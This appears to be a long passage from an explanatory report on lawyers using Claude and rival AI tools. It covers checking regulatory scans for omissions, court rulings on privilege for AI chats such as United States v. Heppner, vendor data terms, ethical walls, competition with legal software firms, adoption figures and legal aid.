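Nobody has published a LaborBench score for the matrix, which may do better or worse than any of these tools. LaborBench also covers only one field of law and rules already in force. A horizon scan has to cover bills that may never pass and dates that may move, so good results on LaborBench would not show that a scan is complete.

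### Looking for a rule that is missing

If Claude wrongly marks Texas "yes" in a matrix and links to a statute, a lawyer can read the statute and correct the mark. A wrong "no" is harder to check because, like an overlooked contract clause, it may have nothing to link to. Afane and colleagues had this problem with the 69 rules STARA missed, for which the system had retrieved nothing they could examine. But the matrix still has a row for Texas, so a lawyer who doubts the answer knows which state's law to check.

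A horizon scan does not show which rules Claude missed. If Claude had not found the Colorado law, the retailer's timeline would still have looked complete. If the retailer had also hired remote staff in California without mentioning it, the timeline would have omitted the California rules too, and all its links would still have worked.

A lawyer can measure this by running the scan on finished work, as with tabular review. If the lawyer lists twenty rules that affected a client last year and the scan finds fifteen, it missed a quarter. The test works best with fairly obscure rules, since almost any tool will find well-known ones like the AI Act.

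Another is to compare the scan with a list that someone else compiled, such as a law firm's tracker. Suppose the scan finds 24 rules, the tracker lists 20, and 16 appear on both. The scan has found 80% of the tracker's rules. If it has also found 80% of all rules, the total is 30. The two lists together contain 28 different rules, so about two are probably missing from both. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The method assumes that the lists are independent, but an obscure rule is likely to be missing from both, so the true number missing is probably higher.

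The lawyer can also ask Claude which sources it searched, when it searched them, and which rules it rejected and why, none of which appears in the finished timeline. The list of rejected rules would be especially useful to the retailer. If the list included "Colorado automated decisions law: does not apply, company makes no automated decisions", the person who bought the hiring software would immediately see the mistake.

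Scans also need repeating, and a fixed schedule may not be enough. A retailer that ran one on the first of every month would have learned of Colorado's new law 18 days after the governor signed it. For the few laws that matter most, the lawyer can follow the regulator's updates directly. The Colorado Attorney General, for example, runs a free mailing list for these rules.

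## Confidentiality and privilege when legal work goes through Claude

A horizon scan needs a description of the client's business, and tabular review needs the client's contracts, so a lawyer who uses either one sends client material to an outside company. American law protects this material through three separate rules.

Attorney-client privilege protects a communication between a lawyer and a client from disclosure to an opponent if they keep it confidential and its purpose is legal advice. A client who voluntarily shows the communication to an outsider usually loses the privilege.

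Work-product protection covers material that people prepare for a lawsuit, such as notes on a witness. It normally survives disclosure to an outsider, unless that outsider is an opponent or likely to pass the material to one. But a judge can order a party to hand over some work product if the other side shows a substantial need for it, whereas substantial need isn't enough to obtain privileged communications.

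The duty of confidentiality is much wider than privilege. It covers nearly everything a lawyer learns while representing a client, whether or not anyone is suing. A client's price list is not privileged, for example, but the lawyer still can't give it to a competitor. According to GC AI, which sells AI software to in-house lawyers, the ABA's Formal Opinion 512 tells lawyers to assess the risks to confidentiality and read the supplier's terms before entering client information. Vaquill AI adds that lawyers sometimes need the client's informed consent first.

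The law firm KJK argues in *Confidentiality, Privilege, and Work Product* (2026) that the principles behind all three rules have not changed, but that AI changes how much can leak and how fast. Judges have still disagreed about how to apply them to chatbot conversations.

### United States v. Heppner

Federal prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, a company executive, of defrauding investors in GWG Holdings of more than $150 million. In 2025, after he received a grand jury subpoena and knew he was the target of the investigation, Heppner used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. His lawyers had not asked him to. When FBI agents arrested him that November, they searched his home and seized material including about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude.

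Heppner's lawyers claimed privilege. They argued that he had given Claude information that came from them, that he had written the reports in order to talk to them, and that he had later shared the reports with them. Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan ruled for the government on 10 February 2026 and published his reasons a week later. Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, gave three grounds for refusing privilege:

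1. Claude is not a lawyer. Privilege requires "a trusting human relationship" with a licensed professional who owes the client duties and can face discipline. Rakoff thought this ground was enough by itself.
2. The exchanges were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy told users that it collected their prompts and Claude's answers, used them for training, and might disclose them to third parties, including government regulators.
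3. Heppner was not seeking legal advice from a lawyer. Rakoff called this a closer question. Because no lawyer had sent Heppner to Claude, what mattered was whether he wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and Claude tells users that it cannot give formal legal advice.

The reports did not become privileged when Heppner later showed them to his lawyers. They were not work product either, because he had acted on his own and the reports did not reflect his lawyers' strategy when he wrote them.

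Rakoff wrote in a footnote that even if some of the information Heppner typed in had been privileged, he gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. This footnote may matter to more people than the main ruling, because a client who pastes a lawyer's letter into a personal Claude account to have it explained could lose the privilege in the same way.

The opinion suggests that privilege may be easier to claim when a lawyer directs the use of Claude. If Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, Rakoff wrote, it "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a skilled professional working as the lawyer's agent. Courts have long extended privilege to some of these helpers, such as an accountant who explains a client's books to the lawyer. Rakoff did not rule on whether privilege would also cover Claude in that role.

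Cleary Gottlieb lawyers Mukhi, Kolodner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* that Rakoff did not consider whether Heppner had opted out of training, or whether anyone at Anthropic would ever have read his chats. They also think a court should easily distinguish a closed business system that does not permit disclosure to third parties. That would answer Rakoff's second ground but not his first, because Claude is not a lawyer on a business plan either.

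### Rulings that protected AI exchanges

On the day Rakoff announced his decision, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make Sohyon Warner hand over her exchanges with ChatGPT. Warner was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the employer had asked for everything about her use of AI in the case. In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.*, Patti (2026) found that the request was late, that the material was at best marginally relevant, and that it was work product in any case. Patti also found that using ChatGPT had not waived the protection, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and Warner had not disclosed anything to an adversary.

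In March a magistrate judge in Colorado reached a similar result for another plaintiff without a lawyer. Dominguez Braswell (2026), in *Morgan v. V2X, Inc.*, relied on the text of the federal civil rule, which protects material prepared by a party as well as by a party's lawyer. She distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had acted apart from his lawyers. She also doubted that people give up all confidentiality by using a service that stores their data, because Gmail users would then give it up too.

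The email comparison is a good answer to Rakoff's second ground, since lawyers and clients have emailed each other through outside providers for decades without losing privilege. It is a weaker answer to his first, because an email provider carries a message to a lawyer, whereas Heppner's messages went only to Claude.

Both plaintiffs were acting as their own lawyers. The Texas Business Court went further in June, in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital*, by protecting the ChatGPT conversations of a businessman whose company had lawyers. According to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026), the judge expressly rejected the reasoning in *Heppner*. But he also ordered the company to disclose all the discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT. (Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant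 documents.)

The next day, a New York court dealt with a subpoena sent directly to an AI company. The plaintiffs in *Assini v. Hayward* wanted the prompts and uploads of a defendant without a lawyer, along with the AI's answers. Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs From Discovery* (2026) reports that the court blocked the subpoena entirely.

Expert witnesses get less protection, because the other side is entitled to test their methods. In May a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered a party to produce the prompts its expert had used to narrow down the documents behind her report. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a district judge has also treated such prompts as part of the basis for an expert's opinions. Nobody in that case had kept a complete record of them. A lawyer who gives an expert a table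 from tabular review should therefore also save the questions that produced it.

All the rulings in favour of protection concern work product, which depends on an actual or expected lawsuit. They help a litigator who runs cite check on a draft brief, but offer little to a lawyer who reviews supply contracts for a purchase when nobody expects to sue. That lawyer has to rely on privilege, where *Heppner* is strictest.

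### Documents that belong to the other side

In many lawsuits, a judge issues a protective order limiting what each side may do with the other's confidential documents. A lawyer can violate such an order by using Claude, even if the lawyer's own work stays protected.

In *Morgan*, for example, the court barred both sides from putting confidential information into an AI tool unless its provider is contractually forbidden to store the information, use it for training, or disclose it to anyone who isn't essential to the service. Any third party that receives the information must accept equally strict terms, and the user must be able to have it deleted. Dominguez Braswell acknowledged that these requirements would rule out most free and cheap AI tools, which would disadvantage people without lawyers.

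The condition about third parties also applies to Claude's connectors. If a connector passes the text to another company's AI service, the lawyer needs to know what that company has agreed to.

In a Kansas case, Alan Tillman, defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb, had agreed to certify certain safeguards in writing before he submitted Airbnb's confidential documents to an AI tool. He kept the documents on his own hard drive and let OpenAI's Codex, an AI agent, read the folder, then argued that he had uploaded nothing. Robinson (2026), in *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*, reports that on 2 December 2026 the judge rejected this argument, barred him from using AI on those documents and ordered him to pay some of Airbnb's costs. She refused to ban him from using AI in the rest of the case.

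Either side could still object to the decision, which depended on the wording of one order. Claude Cowork also works in a user's folders, and a connector can give Claude access to a firm's whole document store. A lawyer who grants that access should first check whether it covers an opponent's documents. Tillman also admitted that he could not certify what happened in his provider's backup systems, and a small law firm might have the same difficulty.

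### What Anthropic promises on each plan

Anthropic's consumer terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans. According to Vaquill AI, these terms let Anthropic train on a user's chats unless the user opts out. If the user allows training, Anthropic may keep the data for up to five years in a form that does not identify the user.

Under its commercial contract with Team and Enterprise customers, Anthropic does not train on their content by default. Enterprise customers' administrators also decide how long Anthropic keeps that content. For companies that build their own legal software on Claude, Anthropic's development kit includes audit logs, which record what the software did.

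Administrators can also stop Claude from reading files and emails with certain Microsoft sensitivity labels, such as "highly confidential". Anthropic's *Block files and email by sensitivity label, now generally available* describes this as working on a "best-effort basis", so a firm should not rely on it alone to protect a secret matter.

Some customers can get zero data retention, under which Anthropic does not store their prompts or Claude's answers after processing. Zero retention makes misuse harder to detect, which worries Anthropic more as its models become more capable. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a compromise in September: the data is stored, but in cloud storage that the customer controls. Anthropic planned to introduce this system in phases from the autumn and to give eligible customers zero retention on Claude Fable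 5 and 5.1 until it was ready.

Keeping less data also has a drawback. On 3 December the US Attorney General told federal prosecutors to examine whether a company under investigation can give a reliable account of what its AI systems did. As Robinson (2026) explains in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, the memo gives zero data retention as an example of a choice whose reasonableness prosecutors should question. The memo creates no new legal duty to keep records, but an in-house team that chooses zero retention would be wise to write down why and keep its own copy of important work.

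Anthropic says in *Using Claude for Legal Work* that lawyers can use Claude without endangering privilege or confidentiality "with the right configuration and the right practices". It adds that this is its own view, not legal advice, and that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the client and the matter. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying yes, but its qualifications are fair.

The table applies Rakoff's three grounds to Heppner and to two users of the legal artifacts. The last two columns are predictions, since Rakoff did not rule on either situation in *Heppner*.

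| Question | Heppner, acting alone | Lawyer running tabular review on Enterprise | Employee using the legal intake tool on Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a lawyer involved? | No | Yes, the lawyer uses Claude to advise a client | Only indirectly, through guidance the lawyers approved |
| Is the exchange confidential? | No, under the privacy policy | Probably, depending on the contract | Probably, depending on the contract |
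| Is the purpose legal advice? | Not from a lawyer | Yes | Arguably, because the lawyers set up the tool |

The intake tool poses the greatest risk to privilege of any of the artifacts because a lawyer might not be involved in the exchange. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that Rakoff's reasoning extends to some business services of this kind. It suggests setting up such chatbots as agents of the company's lawyers and having a lawyer oversee their use. A company could also have the tool send anything about a dispute or an investigation straight to a person.

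A promise not to train on content addresses only part of Rakoff's second ground, because he also relied on Anthropic's collection of the chats and its right to disclose them. A lawyer should therefore read the commercial contract's terms on collection and disclosure. Zero retention at Anthropic would not have kept Heppner's documents from the FBI, which found them in his home.

### Sharing an artifact across an ethical wall

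A law firm may act for two clients whose interests conflict, if the rules allow it and the clients agree. The firm then sets up an ethical wall, which usually means separate teams, locked folders and an instruction not to discuss the work. A shared artifact can pass information between the teams even if no one opens a locked folder.

Anthropic says its sharing settings "ensure privacy and support ethical walls between teams", but doesn't explain how in the announcement. People who open an artifact use their own connections, so a lawyer who can't read a folder in the document store can't use someone else's artifact to fetch files from that folder.

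That protects the files, but not text that Claude has already copied from them, such as the quotations in a tabular review. A matter board can reveal a secret even without quotations, because a colleague on the other side of the wall who sees a row that reads "possible bid for Northway Foods" learns most of what the wall is meant to hide.

Suppose the manufacturer that is buying a smaller rival hires a law firm to review the rival's 40 supply agreements. One supplier, Brackley Castings, is also a client of the firm, and a separate team is advising it on a price increase. Both clients have agreed to this on condition that the firm keeps the teams apart.

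A lawyer working on the purchase adds a column called "Our advice" to the table. The entry for Brackley reads: "Can terminate if ownership changes. Offer up to 8% more to keep it." The lawyer wants a tax colleague to add a question about the agreements. To save time, the lawyer shares the table with the whole firm.

A lawyer on Brackley's team opens it. The link to the agreement fails because the document store blocks that team, but the advice is in the table itself. The lawyer now knows the most the manufacturer would pay. Using the figure would betray the manufacturer, and the lawyer can't advise Brackley on price as if the figure were unknown. The firm has probably breached its duty of confidentiality to the manufacturer, and it may have to stop acting for one or both clients. The manufacturer's privilege may well survive, because the manufacturer itself never chose to disclose the advice.

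Now suppose the firm had shared the table only with the manufacturer, whose finance manager then invited the rival's finance manager to check the end dates of the agreements. The rival's manager can read all 40 rows, so this time someone at the client has shown a lawyer's advice to the other side of a deal. If Brackley later sued over the supply agreement, it could argue that the manufacturer had waived privilege over the advice column. The manufacturer might reply that it and the rival had a common legal interest in completing the sale, but courts differ on how far that exception goes.

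Work-product protection would probably not help, because the lawyer wrote the column to complete a purchase, not to prepare for a lawsuit. The quotations in the other columns were never privileged, because copying a supply agreement into a table does not make it a confidential communication with a lawyer.

The rival would still know about the 8% even if the finance manager lost access. The firm could have prevented both problems by making two tables, one with only the terms of the agreements and the other with the advice, and sharing each with named people. Hiding a column might not be enough, since the data could still be in the artifact. Before sending an invitation, the lawyer can also open the artifact from a test account with the recipient's permissions to see what appears.

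## The law firms, rivals and legal aid groups involved

Foley & Lardner and Goodwin, two large American law firms, were among those that helped Anthropic develop the October artifacts. On its product page, Anthropic calls the law firms' help "input" and doesn't say which firms helped with which artifacts. Input could mean anything from a few comments on a prototype to months of joint design, so it is unclear how closely cite check or the deviation board reflects either firm's practice.

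Foley & Lardner helped with Claude's tools but relies mainly on others. *Foley Advances Its AI-First Approach Through Strategic Execution* reports that the firm gave all 1,100 of its lawyers Harvey after a pilot programme the year before. They also have Microsoft Copilot, CoCounsel, Draftwise, Relativity aiR, the patent tool Patlytics, and the firm's own assistant, FoleyChat. Claude isn't on the list, but Foley's lawyers may well use it indirectly, because Harvey's software uses Claude.

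Freshfields, an international firm based in London, has a separate and closer arrangement. It already uses Claude in its own software, and in May one of its partners, Gerrit Beckhaus, told Lichtenberg that the firm was also developing workflows with Anthropic that handle multi-step legal tasks from start to finish. Freshfields also advised Anthropic, along with Wilson Sonsini, on the plans it filed in October to sell shares to the public, according to Law360's *Wilson Sonsini, Freshfields Advise Anthropic's IPO Filing*.

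Lawyers generally can't act against a current client without consent, so Freshfields might have to turn away a company that wanted to sue Anthropic. A client that asks Freshfields which AI product to buy should know about these ties, even if the advice is sound.

Lawyers can also build tools without Anthropic's help, as one did at the litigation firm Quinn Emanuel. Lichtenberg reports that Christopher Kercher, a partner there, had hardly any coding experience when he used Claude to create the firm's litigation software for a trial. He gave Claude a chronology, key excerpts and the themes of the case, much as he would brief a partner who joined halfway through. A firm that works this way pays for Claude but doesn't have to show Anthropic's product team how it prepares for trial.

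### What a firm gains and gives away

Clients are one reason for firms to take part. Foley's chief operating officer, Jen Patton, says that clients who adopt AI "expect the same innovation from us". Firms that comment on a tool early can also get it changed to suit their lawyers. An employment lawyer might point out that a table of severance terms needs separate columns for salary and unpaid bonuses. An engineer might not think of that, which would leave the firm to correct every table itself.

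The drawback is that Anthropic then sells the improved tool to the firm's competitors and clients. In the earlier example, a lawyer could read the 40 supply agreements in twenty hours or check them through source links in four. At $500 an hour, the bill would fall from $10,000 to $2,000. The client's own lawyers might run the table themselves, in which case the firm would earn nothing. Tommie Tavares-Ferreira of the legal services company Lawtrades called the May release "a clear win" for in-house teams with little money, in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pushes Deeper Into Legal Work With Claude Updates* (2026).

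The loss depends on how the firm charges. If the firm had agreed to a fixed fee of $6,000 for the review, it would earn $300 an hour by reading everything and $1,500 an hour by checking the table. A firm that bills by the hour has to change its prices, find more work or accept less money.

Refusing to help Anthropic would not save the $10,000 if another firm could give the same advice. Most lawyers who handle company sales know that a contract table needs a column for change of control. Far fewer firms know how far a particular supplier will move on price, and much of that knowledge comes from clients' confidential business.

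A firm can fairly easily help design an artifact such as the deviation board without handing over its fallback positions, because each customer adds its own playbook. The samples need more care, because if a firm supplied a clause from a real deal, someone in the same industry might recognise the client even with the names removed.

A firm probably has more to gain than to lose from advising on the layout of a table or the labels on a board, which a rival could copy from the finished product anyway. It has more to lose if Anthropic asks for its negotiating positions or the reasoning behind them. Freshfields' workflows may come closer to requiring such information than a gallery artifact does, because a tool that completes a whole legal task has to include more of the lawyer's method.

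### Supplier, partner and competitor

The legal software companies have a similar problem with Anthropic, and more at stake. Harvey, Legora, Eve and the patent software company Solve Intelligence all build products on Claude. Anthropic connects Claude to some of these companies' products, but it also now sells tools that do some of the same work.

Legora is Anthropic's customer, competitor and connector partner. Anthropic's 2025 account of how Legora uses Claude lists tabular review among the features that run on the model. The October gallery contains an artifact also called tabular review, which likewise pulls terms out of a stack of documents. Anthropic promoted Legora's connector in the same announcement. A law firm can therefore get tabular review from Legora, which pays Anthropic for the model, or directly from Anthropic.

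Anthropic could undercut software companies that use Claude in their products. Suppose reviewing a batch of contracts costs Anthropic $20 in computing, and it charges a software company $50 to use Claude for the work. The software company also has to pay its own staff, so it charges the law firm $80. Anthropic could offer the firm a similar tool for $60 and keep $40, before the cost of building it, instead of the $30 it makes from the software company.

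But if Anthropic pushed too hard, the software company could switch to a Google or OpenAI model, and Anthropic would lose the $30 per batch. Harvey already sells access to models from more than one developer and offers its product inside Microsoft's software, so it has alternatives to Anthropic.

Allens (2026) noted that shares in several providers of legal AI, including Thomson Reuters, fell notably after the first legal plugin came out in February. The plugin was only a starter kit, so investors were probably reacting more to what Anthropic might release next. The fall doesn't show that law firms were cancelling their subscriptions.

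On 24 February Anthropic announced partnerships with Harvey; LegalZoom, which sells legal services to the public; and Intapp, which makes software for professional firms. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Makes Next AI Push with Harvey, LegalZoom and Intapp* (2026), the news signalled to investors that Anthropic would work alongside existing software, and it did not set off a similar selloff. Anthropic took the same approach in May, when it released connectors to other companies' products together with its own plugins. It gave investors some further information on 10 November, when it updated its stock-market filing, according to Law360's *What Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals About Legal Tech Ties*.

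Anthropic's Mark Pike told Bloomberg Law that the May release was "a better together story". Rudy DeFelice, who advises corporate legal teams at the consultancy Harbor, called the overlap between the new plugins and products built on Claude "obvious". Both can be right, because the release affects companies differently. Midpage sells access to case law, which Claude needs, so a connector may bring it customers. A company that mainly sells good contract instructions on top of Claude has less protection against competition from the plugins.

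Thomson Reuters has Westlaw's collection of law, but it also sells CoCounsel to the lawyers Anthropic wants as customers. Its chief product officer, Wong (2026), recalled a widely shared post about a general counsel who tested Claude on a contract and found that it had drawn on Wikipedia. Wong has a competing product to sell, but the anecdote shows why Thomson Reuters expects lawyers to keep paying for its sources, whichever model they use. Legora's plan to build a citator suggests that it also wants its own material.

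Zach Posner, co-founder of The LegalTech Fund, thinks Anthropic might get 80% of the way to being a proper supplier of legal technology and struggle with the rest. His fund invests in specialist suppliers, so he has a financial interest in this view. The Legal Agent Benchmark gives it some support, because Claude Fable 5 met most of the criteria but fully passed few of the tasks. A specialist whose product runs on the same model would still have to prove that the product can do the rest.

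Another concern for the specialists is that lawyers may stop opening their products first. Lawyers used to open a legal product that called on a model in the background. Artificial Lawyer expects some to start in Claude instead and bring in other tools when they need them. Claude then chooses which connected tool to call. If a firm has connected two case law services, Claude might send most searches to one, and the firm might then cancel the other.

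### Google, OpenAI and Microsoft

Three other large AI companies released legal products within five months of Claude for Legal. Ambrogi finds that all four follow essentially the same model, with legal skills or agents, connectors to specialist products, and a promise that lawyers can do more of their work in one place.

| Company and product | Launch in 2026 | Legal content | Outside products | Where lawyers use it |
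|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude for Legal | May | Plugins, and artifacts since October | More than 20 connectors at launch and over 60 added since | Claude, Word and Outlook |
| Google, Gemini Enterprise for Legal | August | Legal skills or agents | Connectors to specialist legal products | Gemini Enterprise |
| OpenAI, Astra for Law | September | A GPT-6 model tailored for legal work | 26 plugins at launch | ChatGPT |
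| Microsoft, Copilot for Legal | October | More than 20 legal skills | Plugins from 25 named products | Word and Copilot Cowork |

(Microsoft's Cowork, where Copilot carries out longer tasks across files, emails and meetings, shares its name with Anthropic's.)

Outside products distinguish the AI assistants less than one might expect from the totals. At least eight suppliers have agreed to connect their products to Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot: Harvey, Legora, Thomson Reuters, iManage, NetDocuments, Everlaw, Descrybe and LegalZoom. The Model Context Protocol makes it easier to connect a product to several assistants. Relativity, which makes software for sorting evidence, used it to connect to ChatGPT.

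The same supplier may offer different products on different platforms. Thomson Reuters offers its research service through Claude, but on Microsoft's list it appears only with HighQ, a system for managing documents and transactions that would be little help to a litigator who needs case law. OpenAI's list was harder to assess at launch. Ambrogi (2026), in *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal*, reported that the company named only four of its 26 plugin suppliers and did not answer when he asked for the rest. He used the suppliers' own announcements to compile a partial list of twelve, which included the Free Law Project's CourtListener.

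Coverage of foreign law matters most for the jurisdiction matrix. Legal Data Hunter, a research service that connects to both Claude and Copilot, holds more than 31 million documents from over 160 jurisdictions, according to Anthropic. Trellis, which also connects to both, specialises in American state trial courts. A firm comparing Claude and Copilot for building the matrix would learn more by running the same question through each than by counting connectors.

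OpenAI's offering includes a model tailored for legal work, whereas Anthropic and Microsoft mostly add instructions and tools to general models. A later version leads Artificial Analysis's current ranking, but its score is so low that a lawyer would still have to check most of its work for omissions.

Microsoft's advantage is that lawyers already write in Word. When a lawyer asks Copilot to revise an agreement, Copilot generates the change to a clause and Word applies it as an ordinary tracked change, which preserves formatting. For a new agreement, Copilot can draw on approved precedents that the firm stores in SharePoint, Microsoft's document system. Claude can also make tracked changes in Word, so the difference may be small for a firm that has already installed Claude, but other firms would first need to approve another supplier.

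Several of Microsoft's skills overlap with those in Anthropic's gallery. Copilot can check an agreement against a playbook, compare terms across a set of contracts and track deadlines. It can also trace related agreements to work out which terms remain in force, which would help catch amendments that, if missed, can make a contract table wrong. Ambrogi's summary of the skills does not include a citation checker or a timeline of upcoming regulations, so Anthropic may have the more complete set of ready-made tools for those two jobs.

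A firm that stores its contracts in iManage can connect them to any of the three products, so it can change AI supplier without moving its files. The matter board is harder to replace, because it holds records inside Claude and colleagues get used to working from it. A firm that wants to be able to switch should test whether it can export those records before it relies on the board. Using many tools, as Foley does, is another way to avoid depending on one company, but it means training lawyers on all of them and paying for some that overlap.

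### How many lawyers use AI

In a 2026 survey of general counsel by FTI Consulting and Relativity, which sells AI software to lawyers, 87% reported that their teams used generative AI. The figure was 44% a year earlier and 20% in 2023, according to Anthropic's *Deploying Claude across the legal industry*. A team counts towards the 87% even if only one of its lawyers occasionally uses a chatbot, so the figure doesn't measure how much work teams do with AI.

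Law firms and suppliers publish their own figures. The British firm Clyde & Co told Microsoft that nearly 90% of its staff had adopted Copilot after a year of effort, and it has decided to buy everyone a premium licence. Thomson Reuters said in February that CoCounsel had one million users across 107 countries and territories. More than 20,000 legal professionals signed up for an Anthropic webinar in the spring.

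These figures aren't comparable. Clyde & Co's is a share of one firm, Thomson Reuters' is a worldwide total for one product, and the webinar figure counts sign-ups, which involve no commitment. Anthropic has also disclosed that legal work is the top job function among the heaviest users of Claude Cowork. This is better evidence of regular use, but it doesn't include the number of lawyers.

Time savings are also hard to judge from the suppliers' examples. Aneesh Mehta, a senior lawyer at Microsoft, says that a contract review that might once have taken him an hour can often take several minutes with Copilot. The saving would be large if those minutes include checking the whole agreement for missing clauses, but much smaller if they cover only the first pass.

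Chris Audet, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Bloomberg Law that clients ask whether to invest next in general or specialist products, and that he expects both to last. An in-house team of three with varied work may do well with Claude alone, while a firm with hundreds of patent lawyers has more reason to pay for a product that handles only patents.

### Legal aid groups and law schools

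Roughly 80% of people in civil cases appear in court without a lawyer, according to Anthropic. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Expands Claude for the Legal Industry* reports that in May the company announced partnerships with the Free Law Project, the Justice Technology Association and others that work to bring legal help to people who can't get it. Claude users pay nothing extra for these partners' connectors. One partner, Courtroom5, helps people who represent themselves. Its chief executive, Sonja Ebron, says in Lichtenberg's article that people usually discover their rights only after the chance to use them has passed.

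In October Anthropic added funding for public interest groups that build artifacts for access-to-justice work, and for legal education programmes that teach students to build with Claude. It is also starting a Legal Ambassadors Program, in which legal professionals learn from one another. The ambassadors could share useful warnings as well as tips, though they may not be the best source of advice on Claude's competitors.

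The limits on sharing artifacts will affect legal aid groups. A tenants' group could build an artifact that looks up each county's eviction rules and share it with tenants. As outsiders, the tenants could read the answers the group had prepared but couldn't ask about their own eviction notices. Tenants who made their own copies on the free plan couldn't connect them to a source of law. Unless Anthropic relaxes these limits for the groups it funds, an artifact will be more useful to a group's staff than to the people they help.

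Anthropic's legal tools also depend on a lawyer to judge the result. Suppose a tenant has five days to answer an eviction claim and Claude gives the deadline as fifteen. A housing lawyer would probably notice at once, but the tenant might wait until the second week and lose the home without a hearing. People without lawyers already account for most of the entries in Charlotin's database, and many probably had no subscription to a legal database or colleague to check their work.

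Those entries do not prove that such people would be better off without AI. The database leaves out everyone who used a chatbot to find the right form or meet a deadline, and many would otherwise have no help. But an error can do severe harm, and a person who is frightened and short of time will find it hard to detect one. It is also harder for them to keep information confidential, because few free or cheap tools would meet conditions like those in *Morgan v. V2X*.

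A legal clinic avoids part of this problem because students prepare the work under a qualified lawyer's supervision. Law professor Seth Chandler, quoted in beSpacific's *Anthropic just rolled out Claude for Legal* (2026), thinks the clinic plugin could reduce the cost of legal aid by building the supervisor's teaching methods into the tool's settings. If a supervisor who now reviews ten cases a week could review fifteen with the same care, five more people would get help. That gain would disappear if Claude's drafts took longer to correct than the students' own.

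Chandler also welcomed the free CourtListener connector as a way around what he calls the "Westlaw/Lexis duopoly". The connector will help most with finding and reading opinions. CourtListener is not a citator, so a clinic would still need one before filing anything.

The harder question for law schools is what students should do by hand. A student who learns to build a contract table with Claude gains a skill that firms like Foley want. But the lawyer who checks that table has to suspect that the definition of "assignment" might include a change-of-control rule, and most lawyers learn to suspect such things by reading many contracts. A course could teach both skills by having students read a set of agreements first, then run the same set through Claude and explain every difference.
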